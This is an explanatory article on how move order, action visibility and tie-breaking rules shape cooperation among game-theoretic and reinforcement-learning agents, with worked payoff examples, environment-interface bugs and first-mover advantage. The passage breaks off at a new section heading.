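# How turn order and move timing shape cooperation among learning agents

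## What changes when agents move in turn instead of at the same time?

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and does better in some outcomes than in others, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. When several agents share an environment, the result for each depends on what the others do, and it can also depend on when each of them acts. For example, two firms may announce prices on the same morning or on alternate days, and two programs may send their actions to a simulator in the same time step or one after the other. Timing is a practical matter for agents that learn by trial and error, because whoever builds their environment also chooses the timing.

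The terms used here come from game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first put in general mathematical form in 1944. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, what each player knows when it acts, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. A strategy specifies an action for every situation in which a player might have to choose. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff it can get against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for any player.

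Timing matters in a different way in each of three small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs used here come from a laboratory experiment with paid participants, reported in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022). A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50, the "temptation" payoff, and the cooperator gets 12, the "sucker" payoff. The game is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, and its payoffs here are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together, but A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky.

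| Game (first option / second option) | Both take the first | A first, B second | A second, B first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 40, 40 | 12, 50 | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky (Bach / Stravinsky) | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

*A's payoff stands before B's in each cell.*

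### Each game at the same time, and in turn

When players move simultaneously, neither knows the other's current choice. In the dilemma, a player earns 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The stag hunt has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, but doubt about the other player can keep a hunter from choosing stag. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if *p* exceeds three quarters. As Skyrms points out, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects only 2 from stag and so chooses hare. Strategic risk is what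 a player stands to lose by cooperating when unsure whether the other will.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the friends are in equilibrium when they attend the same concert, but the payoffs don't determine which one. In another equilibrium, each picks at random, going to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then meet only 12 times in 25 and earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 that either would get if they went to the other's favourite together. Friends who play often may settle into a convention, a stable way to coordinate such as taking turns or always deferring to the same person.

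When players move in turn, the second sees what the first has done. Theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out the last decision first, then treat its result as known when they examine the decision before it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover gets 50 instead of 40 by defecting if the first mover cooperated, and 25 instead of 12 by defecting if the first mover defected, so it defects either way. The first mover can foresee this. It would get 12 by cooperating and 25 by defecting, so it defects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through a version in which the two prisoners have agreed beforehand to stay silent. The agreement makes no difference, because the prisoner who moves first expects the other to break it and so confesses.

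In the stag hunt, moving in turn removes the first mover's doubt about whether its partner will join. A second mover that sees the first hunt stag gets 4 by joining and 3 by leaving, so it joins. The first mover can therefore expect 4 from hunting stag and 3 from not hunting it, so it hunts stag. Macaques and capuchins also coordinated better in a stag hunt when they could watch their partner's choice, according to *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game*.

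In Bach or Stravinsky, the second mover, B, follows the first mover, A, to either hall, because 2 or 3 is better than 0. A therefore picks its favourite, Bach, and gets 3. The friends always meet, and the turn order determines who gives way. B cannot credibly threaten to go to Stravinsky no matter what, because once A is at the Bach concert, B loses 2 by carrying out the threat. If A believed the threat, A would go to Stravinsky too, and this pair of strategies would be a Nash equilibrium, but backward induction rules it out. B would need a commitment, some way to fix its choice so that A has to take it as given. Economists call the first mover in such games the leader and the other the follower. The outcome in which the leader chooses best, given the follower's best response, is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

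Seeing an earlier move removes doubt about that move, but doubt was not the obstacle to cooperation in the one-round dilemma. It can become one in a repeated game, where the same players play the same game round after round and experimenters usually fix the probability of another round. Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For example, players with the payoffs above and a three-in-four chance of another round might choose between two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two players with the conditional strategy earn an average of 160 each over the whole game. If a permanent defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector averages 125 and the cooperator 87. Two permanent defectors average 100 each. Each strategy is now a best response to itself, so choosing between them carries strategic risk.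 Moving in turn may therefore affect cooperation over many rounds even though it does not produce cooperation in a single round.

### Why the clock is not the cause

The timing of moves mattered in these arguments only because the second mover knew the first move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns, one of which commits itself months before the other. If neither knows the other's plan when it decides, they are still playing a simultaneous game. By the same reasoning, two agents are playing a simultaneous game if a program calls one after the other but hides the first agent's answer from the second.

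In theory, the order of moves does not matter if players cannot see them, a principle that Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern. People do not always behave this way. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues with a game like Bach or Stravinsky, players who moved at the same time played close to the equilibrium in which both choose at random. When players knew who had moved first, but not what that player had chosen, they tended to settle on the first mover's favourite. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, explain such results by "virtual observability", the idea that people treat an earlier move as if they had seen it. They also found a timing effect in a kind of three-player stag hunt, where players do not favour different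 outcomes.

Li reproduced that effect in Shanghai but found evidence that timing itself explains little of it. The groups had stayed together for all rounds, with the same person always first and everyone informed of past choices, so a first mover could lead by example from one round to the next. Labelling the players "first", "second" and "last" while they chose simultaneously had just as large an effect. When Li drew new pairs each round in a two-player stag hunt, people took the safe option in 79% of choices when they moved in order without seeing the earlier move, and in 77% when they moved simultaneously, though only 42 people took part in that type of session.

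In the newest evidence, the order of unseen moves affected play in one game but had no detectable effect in another. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, had 108 participants play games with a single equilibrium, so move order could not help them choose between equilibria. In one game, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it gets a bonus of 1 at the other's expense. Undercutting leads to 4, the only equilibrium. When second movers could not see the first claim, 37% of first movers claimed 4, compared with 15% of second movers. But a first mover who imagined being watched should have claimed 8, since the other player would undercut any claim above 4. The game with no detectable effect was a trust game. Capra and colleagues suspect that going first makes people think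 harder about strategy, which would be an effect of human psychology rather than of the game itself. A learning program can respond to the order of unseen moves only if its input reveals that order, in which case agents may use the order as a label to coordinate their actions.

### Four things that "timing" can mean

Order of moves is the sequence in which agents act. Action visibility is the probability that an agent sees the other's current choice before making its own, so it also covers cases between simultaneous and fixed-order play. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020) assign each player such a probability in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*. If the probability is 0 for both players, the game is simultaneous. If it is 0 for one and 1 for the other, they move in a fixed sequence. If a coin toss decides who goes first each round,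 it is one half for each.

Reaction speed is how fast an agent can perceive a move and respond to it. When agents act whenever they are ready, reaction speed affects whether they see each other's moves before choosing their own. An agent that waits is more likely to see the other's move, while two agents that act at nearly the same moment choose without seeing what the other does. If waiting time is limited, however, the slower agent may not see the other's move either.

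Update order describes which agent revises its strategy first or more often, rather than which acts first. In an example from Skyrms, everyone acts at the same time and only the pace of revision differs. A Huntsman plays the stag hunt with each member of a group. Every round, the others switch to the best response to the strategy they last met. The Huntsman revises much less often, and occasionally someone changes strategy by chance. If everyone is hunting hare and the Huntsman happens to switch to stag, the whole group will probably be hunting stag two rounds later. In the long run, the group spends about half its time hunting stag. Skyrms also reviews models without a Huntsman, in which players meet at random or sit in a circle. In those models, small errors leave the population hunting hare nearly all the time.

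### How an agent learns, and why its partner makes that hard

The agents so far have reasoned from a known table of payoffs. A reinforcement learner starts without one. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that have paid. Q-learning, one of the simplest such methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, where the state is whatever the agent can tell about its situation. After each step it corrects the estimate:

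Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random, in case another action is better.

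Suppose two such agents repeat the dilemma, each remembering only the last round, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both have just defected. One agent estimates the value of cooperating in that state at 240, and cooperates. If the partner defects again, the reward is 12 and the agent's highest estimate in the new state is 250. The bracket is then 12 + 225 − 240 = −3, and the estimate for cooperating falls to 239.7. If the partner cooperates instead, the reward is 40 and the highest estimate in the resulting state is 300. The bracket is then 40 + 270 − 240 = 70, and the estimate rises to 247. The agent takes the same action in the same state in both cases, but whether its estimate rises or falls depends on what the partner does at that stage of its own learning.

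The central difficulty when agents learn together is that as one agent improves, the value of the others' actions changes. Researchers call an environment that changes in this way non-stationary. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Q-learning provably reaches the correct values in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, under certain conditions on the learning rate. The proof does not carry over to an environment that contains another learner.

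Moving in turn removes some of this instability, but only for the second mover. Suppose two agents start learning the stag hunt by choosing at random, and care only about the immediate reward. If they move simultaneously, each finds that the stag yields 2 on average and the hare 3, so both drift towards the hare. If they move in turn, the second mover can keep separate estimates for when the first mover chose the stag and when it chose the hare. Joining a stag hunt always yields 4, so that estimate stays accurate even as the first mover's behaviour changes. The first mover's reward for choosing the stag does change, from about 2 while the second mover chooses at random to nearly 4 once the second mover has learned to join. The first mover will discover this improvement only if it still tries the stag occasionally. In theory, moving in turn leads both players to choose the stag, but for learning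 agents the outcome also depends on when each one learns.

### A confusing name: "sequential social dilemmas"

Economists such as Ghidoni and Suetens call a dilemma sequential when the second player learns the first player's choice before deciding. In research on learning agents, the word often describes dilemmas in which cooperating or defecting is a course of behaviour over many steps rather than a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced this usage in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps, and either can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. An agent defects by following a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that often fires at the rival, not by taking any single action.

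Within each step, however, both agents choose at the same time. Leibo and colleagues use a Markov game with simultaneous moves, in which the next state depends on the current state and all agents' actions. Their "sequential social dilemmas" are therefore not evidence about moving in turn. Still, an agent in Gathering can watch its rival turn and line up a shot over several steps, and can move away before the beam arrives. Leibo and colleagues call such decisions only "quasi-simultaneous". An agent cannot see the other's current action, but it can see part of a behaviour that takes many steps before that behaviour is complete.

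## When does a turn-based interface change the game, and when only the code?

In Gathering, both agents choose at the same time within each step, but a program that runs such a game usually carries out their choices one after another. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* that nearly all multi-agent environments have such an internal order, because ordinary code updates one agent at a time. The order may make no difference, affect who gets what, or turn a simultaneous game into a sequential one, depending on what each agent can observe before it chooses and how the program settles conflicting actions.

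### Two ways to program an environment

Learning code exchanges information with an environment through an interface, a fixed set of commands. With a parallel interface, the code sends one action for every agent, the environment takes a step, and it returns all the new observations and rewards together. With a turn-based interface, the environment indicates which agent is next and sends that agent's observation, the agent acts, and the process repeats with the next agent.

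*PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library of 63 environments with a turn-based interface as the default. The library also has a parallel option, because calling agents one by one is slow with very many agents. The field has not settled on one standard. According to *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), most multi-agent environments make their own small changes to a single-agent interface.

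Each kind of interface corresponds to a mathematical model. The parallel interface corresponds to a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which agents move simultaneously and may observe only part of the state.

The turn-based interface corresponds to an agent-environment cycle game, a model Terry and colleagues introduced. Only one agent acts at a time, and a rule picks who acts next. The rule can involve chance or depend on what has just happened, as in Uno, where a card can reverse the order or skip a player. The model treats the environment as an extra player that makes no choices. On its turn it updates the world, and all random changes to the world happen then. Any action can bring a partial reward to any agent, and an agent's reward for its own action is the sum of the partial rewards it receives up to its next turn. For a Q-learner, *r* would be that sum, and *s′*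 would be the state at its next turn, after the others have moved.

### How a turn-based program can run a simultaneous game

Terry and colleagues proved that every partially observable stochastic game has an equivalent cycle game. Their construction adds a slot to the original state for each of the *N* agents. On its turn, each agent records its action in its own slot, which changes nothing else and gives nobody a reward. After all *N* agents have acted, the environment takes a turn. It draws the next state using the original game's probabilities for that combination of actions, then gives out the rewards. A round of *N* + 1 steps in the cycle game therefore corresponds to one step of the original. Both games start in the same state, and if they give every state the same probability before a round, they also do so after it, so the probabilities match after every round.

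The proof's one condition is that an agent's observation must depend only on *s*, not on the slots. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which players take turns putting a card face down and then turn all the cards over together, so nobody learns anything from going later.

Suppose friend A in Bach or Stravinsky writes "Bach" into the first slot. The game is still simultaneous if B's observation omits that slot, but if the observation includes it, the game is sequential and A gets its favourite. Both programs call the agents in the same loop and differ only in the function that computes B's observation.

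Terry and colleagues also proved the converse, that every cycle game has an equivalent partially observable stochastic game. In the equivalent game, the state records whose turn it is, and only that agent's action has an effect. Either interface can therefore express any game that the other can. However, the proofs do not guarantee that a particular turn-based program implements the simultaneous game its designer intended.

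The conversion tools in PettingZoo follow these constructions. The tool that turns a parallel environment into a turn-based one stores each action and steps the environment only after the last agent has chosen. Until then, every agent gets its observation from the previous cycle. The reverse conversion stops with an error, warning that it is "not generally safe", unless the designer has confirmed that the environment updates only once, at the end of each cycle. If the environment updated after every action, the agents would all choose based on observations from before any of them acted, but each action would change the environment before the next took effect. For games meant to be turn-based, a separate tool passes on only the active agent's action.

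OpenSpiel, a library of games from Google DeepMind, offers the same kind of conversion. According to its *First examples*, one command loads an *n*-player simultaneous game as an equivalent game in which each simultaneous move becomes *n* turns. The two versions can be equivalent only if players can't see the choices others have already made in the current round.

Designers who write a turn-based environment from scratch may not meet that condition. According to PettingZoo's *AEC API*, such an environment updates after each agent's step, and agents receive updated observations before acting. Rewriting a simultaneous dilemma this way lets later agents see any earlier moves that their observations include, which makes the dilemma sequential.

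Updating after each step also rules out actions that work only when agents perform them together. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a heavy vase that a person can lift only with both hands at once. A queue of hidden actions avoids this problem because the environment carries them all out in one step.

### The order hidden inside a single step

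A parallel interface keeps current choices hidden, but the program still has to resolve conflicts (tie-breaking), for example when two agents step into the same square. If the program works through a list of agents, the first on the list may always win. Programmers call this dependence on processing order a race condition.

Suppose Alice and Bob each walk to one of two apples, a large one worth 3 and a small one worth 1, without seeing each other's choice. If both walk to the same apple, a fair coin toss decides who gets it. If Bob goes to the large apple, Alice earns 1.5 on average by going there too and 1 by going to the small one. If Bob goes to the small apple, she earns 3 by going to the large one and 0.5 on average by going to the small one. The large apple is therefore the better choice for Alice whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob, so both walk to it and earn 1.5 on average.

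Now suppose the program processes Alice first, so she wins every tie. She still walks to the large apple. Bob would get nothing there, so he walks to the small one. Alice earns 3 and Bob earns 1. Neither sees the other's move, so the game is still simultaneous, but the tie-breaking rule has changed its payoffs. A researcher who did not know about the rule might think that the agents had developed a convention, or that Alice had learned to exploit Bob.

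Terry and colleagues found a biased tie-break in a popular open-source version of Cleanup, a social dilemma in which apples grow only while a river is clean enough. Researchers still use the game. In the *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) version, an agent loses 1 point of reward when it fires a cleaning beam and gains 1 for each apple, so a selfish agent leaves the cleaning to others.

In the open-source version, a beam travels up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty river tile, which it cleans. The program fires the beams in the order of the agents' labels. Suppose a near tile and a far tile are dirty, and one agent's beam can reach both while the other's can reach only the near one. If the agent that can reach only the near tile is Agent 1, it fires first and cleans that tile, and the other agent's beam then passes over it and cleans the far one. If the labels are swapped, the agent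 that can reach both tiles fires first, and its beam stops at the near one. The far tile stays dirty because the other agent's beam can't reach it. The number of tiles cleaned therefore depends on the labels, even though the agents stand in the same places and take the same actions.

The programmers had handled a more obvious conflict by having the code pick a winner at random when two agents try to occupy the same space, but the bug in the beams went unnoticed for years.

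Terry and colleagues object that the second agent acts on a wrong observation, because the river has changed by the time it fires. But agents in any simultaneous game choose without knowing what the others are doing. The more serious fault is that the result depends on which agent has which label. An agent can learn what difference its label makes if its input includes the label. Otherwise, the same actions in the same positions seem to the agent to have different results at random.

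The bug changes how much two agents achieve by cleaning together, which could affect whether they learn to do it. Terry and colleagues did not compare agents trained with and without the bug, so it is unknown whether it makes them clean more or less. Unlike Alice's priority, the bug does not give one agent a prize, because everyone benefits from a clean river.

Their other case, Pursuit, involves the order in which the agents and the rest of the environment move. Eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random, and each pursuer that helps trap one earns a reward of 5. The pursuers moved first, then the evaders, and then the program checked for captures. A surrounded evader could escape before the check, so the pursuers' reward depended partly on luck.

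Terry and colleagues swapped two lines of code to remove this random part of the reward. Over four runs with each algorithm, average total reward rose by 22.03% with Ape-X DQN, a large-scale form of Q-learning, and by 16.12% with PPO, which adjusts an agent's policy directly. Some of the gain may have come from an easier task rather than better learning, if surrounded evaders could no longer escape before the check. The experiment also did not measure cooperation in a social dilemma, because the pursuers shared one policy and their rewards gave them no incentive to work against each other.

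### Order effects in other environments

In Flatland, a railway simulator, the order in which trains moved once had an effect large enough for competitors to exploit. Its developers explain in AIcrowd's *Unordered close-following agents* that the program moved trains one at a time in index order and updated its table of occupied cells after each move. Train 1 could follow directly behind train 0, which had already left its cell, but train 0 had to leave a one-cell gap when following train 1. In a line of trains in random order, about half of all neighbouring pairs needed a gap, so about a third of the line was empty.

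According to AIcrowd's *Train Close Following*, many entrants who used conventional planning methods sent out their trains in index order to avoid gaps between them. The organisers believed that learning agents would find this harder. They changed the program to consider all intended moves together, which lets up to 50% more trains through a junction in the same time. In a few tests, the change also seemed to improve learning agents' training slightly.

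Flatland's current code still uses agent order to settle conflicts between trains that want the same cell, although its developers write that execution order should not matter. Under the rule they adopted, the train with the lower number gets the cell. POGEMA, another grid environment, gives it to the agent with the higher number by default (*Collision Systems*). Designers can instead keep both agents where they are or let them overlap.

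*MicroVerse* (2026), a simulated world for language-model agents, settles contested moves with a hash, which turns the run's random seed and the agent's identity into an arbitrary-looking but repeatable number. If the hash uses no other inputs, the same agent wins throughout a run, but different agents can win in different runs.

### Does taking turns remove the problem?

Terry and colleagues argue that, for bugs like the one in Cleanup, a turn-based interface "prevents the class entirely". It does prevent outdated observations. If Alice moves first and Bob then receives a new observation, he knows the current state of the world when he acts. But Alice still gets the large apple every time and Bob gets the small one, so they earn 3 and 1, as they did when Alice won every tie. The turn-based interface makes her advantage easy to see in the code but doesn't reduce it, and it also makes the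 game sequential.

A designer can keep the game simultaneous by hiding Alice's choice until Bob has made his. Both may then choose the large apple, and the environment has to break the tie when it carries out their actions. A turn-based interface therefore either changes the game or leaves the tie-breaking problem unsolved.

Terry and colleagues also suggest delaying observations where that makes sense. If the delay is long enough, neither Alice nor Bob has newer information than the other, but the program still needs a rule for who gets the apple.

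If an experiment compares a simultaneous version that breaks ties in favour of one agent with a turn-based version that shows each move to the next agent, the versions differ in both how they break ties and what the agents see. To isolate the effect of seeing earlier moves, an experimenter could run the same turn-based program twice, showing agents the queue of actions in only one run. In both runs, the program would carry out the actions together and use the same tie-breaking rule.

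### Fixed, rotating and random order

A designer who needs a turn order can keep it fixed, rotate it or draw it at random. The effect of each choice depends on what the agents know, as the apple example shows.

| Rule | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Choices hidden, coin toss breaks ties | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Choices hidden, Alice wins every tie | 3 | 1 |
| Choices hidden, priority alternates and both know who has it | 2 | 2 |
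| Choices hidden, priority alternates but neither knows who has it | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alice always moves first and Bob sees her move | 3 | 1 |
| Coin toss decides who moves first, and the other sees the move | 2 | 2 |

*Each agent chooses its best response. The large apple is worth 3 and the small one 1.*

A fixed order prevents clashes but always favours the same agent. Rotation is fair and also prevents clashes, provided the agents know who has priority. If they don't, both walk to the large apple and neither takes the small one. A random order causes the same problem when choices are hidden, but not when the second agent sees the first one's move.

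Learning agents had similar trouble with a changing order in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025). Two agents on a small grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open, so whoever uses the key first must drop it for the other. The agents see only the nine cells around them and receive no signal that the other has dropped the key.

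Most of the algorithms in the study failed to learn this, but agents that used a basic policy-gradient method and remembered their own actions often succeeded. Malenfant and Richards trained these agents under three rules, in which the same agent stepped first in every episode, the two alternated between episodes, or the first was chosen at random each time. Alternation greatly reduced joint success, and random choice almost eliminated it. Malenfant and Richards suggest that when both agents are equally close to the key, a changing order leaves them unsure who will reach it. The agents' observations did not include who would step first, so their situation resembled the alternating rule in the table under which neither knows who has priority.

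This is direct evidence that the order of steps can affect whether learning agents succeed together, but it comes from two agents in a single task. The task involves coordination rather than temptation, because an agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key.

Fixed orders also have an advantage in some teams that share a single goal, but the choice of order matters. In *AOAD-MAT* (2025), a fixed order slightly outperformed a random one. When the agents controlled parts of a simulated body, going from the rear foot to the front foot worked better than the reverse, and an order the system learned worked better still. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared every possible order on two simulated bodies and found large differences, so an environment's default order can limit a team's performance. In both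 systems, later agents respond to the decisions of earlier ones, so changing the order also changes which agents know what others have decided.

The same is true when language models take turns debating a question. In *When Order Matters* (2026), the strongest model's influence on the group's answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

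## Who gains from moving first?

Agents that move later must respond to choices others have already fixed. Economists have studied who benefits from this since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg examined markets with two sellers in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*. He showed that a firm can raise its profit by committing to a larger output than it would choose if both firms moved at the same time, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) recount in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*.

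### A leader in a market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. When the firms decide simultaneously, economists call this Cournot competition. If its rival produces *q*, a firm that produces *x* earns *x*(12 − *x* − *q*), which is highest when *x* = (12 − *q*)/2. This holds for both firms only if each produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

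Now suppose firm A fixes its output first and firm B sees it. B's best response to *x* is (12 − *x*)/2, so A can work out that the price will also be (12 − *x*)/2. A's profit is therefore *x*(12 − *x*)/2, which is highest at *x* = 6. B produces 3, the price falls to 3, and A earns 18 while B earns 9.

A gains 2 by leading, but B loses 7, so their joint profit falls from 32 to 27. If the firms cooperated, each would produce 3, the price would be 6, and they would earn 36 together. Leadership therefore leaves them further from the cooperative outcome than simultaneous play does.

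The leader's output of 6 is not a best response to the follower's 3. If A could still change its output after B chose, it would cut back to 4.5 and earn 20.25. B would foresee this and produce more than 3. Moving first helps A only if A can't change its output later and B knows that.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling extended this idea to wars and everyday disputes, with many examples of people who gain by giving up options. Union negotiators, for instance, may persuade their members that the company can afford $2, so that the negotiators would lose their positions if they accepted much less. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, note that the simplest commitment in Schelling's book, choosing an action and announcing it before the rival acts, is equivalent to having the first move.

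B earns less when it can see A's output, although information usually helps whoever has it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that the follower is worse off because the leader knows the follower is watching. If A believed that B could not see its output, A would produce 4, and B would lose nothing by looking.

### Committing to a random choice

A leader can sometimes do better by committing to choose among its actions with set probabilities instead of committing to a single action. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this in 2006 with the following game.

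| Leader's choice | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

*The leader's payoff stands first in each cell.*

In simultaneous play, top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to tossing a fair coin, left and right are equally good for the follower, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower chooses right. The leader can avoid depending on that choice by committing to play top 49% of the time. Right is then strictly better for the follower, and the leader still averages 3.49.

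The follower must know the probabilities but must not see the result of the toss. If it saw the result, it would play left after top and right after bottom, and the leader would average only 2.5. A turn-based environment that shows each agent the previous agent's action therefore does not provide this kind of leadership. The follower would need to know the leader's policy, perhaps by training against it for many rounds while it stays fixed.

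In two-player games with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in simultaneous play, as von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. This is because the leader can always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium, to which the follower's part is a best response. The result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

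Ties complicate the result, because a follower with several best responses may choose one that is bad for the leader. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, and the guarantee is about how that whole interval compares with the range of equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. According to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), the interval shrinks to a single value in generic games, which have no exact coincidences among payoffs.

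### When it is better to follow

A leader limited to a single, visible action has no such guarantee. In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When they move simultaneously, both choose at random and average 0. If A has to show its coin first, it loses every time. A could avoid this by committing to a fair toss and hiding the result until B has chosen.

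A firm may do better by leading than by moving simultaneously, and better still by following. Suppose two firms choose prices instead of quantities, again with no costs. Each sells 4 units if their prices are equal, and each unit of price difference shifts one sale from the more expensive firm to the cheaper one. A firm's best response to a rival's price *p* is then (4 + *p*)/2, so both charge 4 and earn 16 when they move simultaneously. A leader does best by charging 6. The follower then charges 5, sells 5 units and earns 25, while the leader sells 3 units and earns 18.

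| What the firms choose | Simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | choose 4, earn 16 each | chooses 6, earns 18 | chooses 3, earns 9 |
| Prices | choose 4, earn 16 each | chooses 6, earns 18 | chooses 5, earns 25 |

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that when one of two identical firms moves first, under standard assumptions, which firm earns more depends on how the follower responds. The leader earns more if the follower produces less when the leader produces more. The follower earns more if it raises its price when the leader does, because it benefits from the leader's high price and can undercut it.

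In the price game, joint profit rises from 32 to 43 at the customers' expense, even though the firms meet only once and each cares only about its own profit. So if prices rise when two pricing programs start taking turns, the turn-taking itself could be the reason, even if the programs have not learned to collude.

### When the follower cannot see clearly

These results assume that the follower sees the leader's action correctly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that even slightly noisy observation eliminates the first-mover advantage. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which S is the action a Stackelberg leader would choose and C is the action both players choose in simultaneous play.

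| Leader's choice | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by copying the leader. In simultaneous play, C earns the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so both play C and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's action, the leader chooses S, the follower copies it, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower reads the action correctly only 99% of the time. A follower who was certain that the leader would play S would treat any sighting of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6, so both playing S can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both play C, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

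Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends crucially on excluding mixed strategies. Turocy finds two mixed equilibria in the example. In one, the leader plays S 99% of the time. When the follower sees C, the leader is then equally likely to have played C or S, and the follower responds with S about half the time. This deters the leader from playing C more often, and the leader averages about 4.99, almost the full benefit of leading. An equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the follower's observation is at least 75% accurate. In the other mixed equilibrium, the leader hardly ever plays S.

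*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended this defence to any number of players. In generic games, when the noise is small, at least one equilibrium outcome is close to an outcome that backward induction predicts without noise.

It also matters which equilibrium learning agents reach, and on this question the evidence favours Bagwell. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several classes of learning and evolutionary processes. Only one always led to the leader's preferred outcome under noise: the class in which players continuously shift towards their best response. In typical cases, the players ended up at C in the long run, even as the noise approached zero. These models are simpler than today's learning agents, but they show that learners may not find an equilibrium with a first-mover advantage even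 when one exists.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, participants played four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. The results for experienced players did not support his prediction.

The leader can also lose its advantage if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are then the same as if the action were hidden. A follower that is already certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay. The advantage returns in models where players are not fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider complete certainty about another player's behaviour unrealistic, and argue that followers with any doubt will find it worth looking.

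They also analyse a follower who either sees the leader's action perfectly or sees nothing, and knows which has happened. In their example, a leader gets 7 by choosing a high output if the follower gives way. If the leader switches to the ordinary output, it gets 6 when the follower sees the switch and stops giving way, but 10 when the follower sees nothing and still gives way. If the follower sees the leader's action with probability *p*, the leader has no reason to switch as long as 7 is at least 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least three quarters. Leadership can therefore survive without randomisation when the follower misses a quarter of the leader's moves, whereas in Bagwell's example misreading 1% of them rules this out. For a designer, missing observations may have a very different effect from wrong ones.

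### Many players in a row

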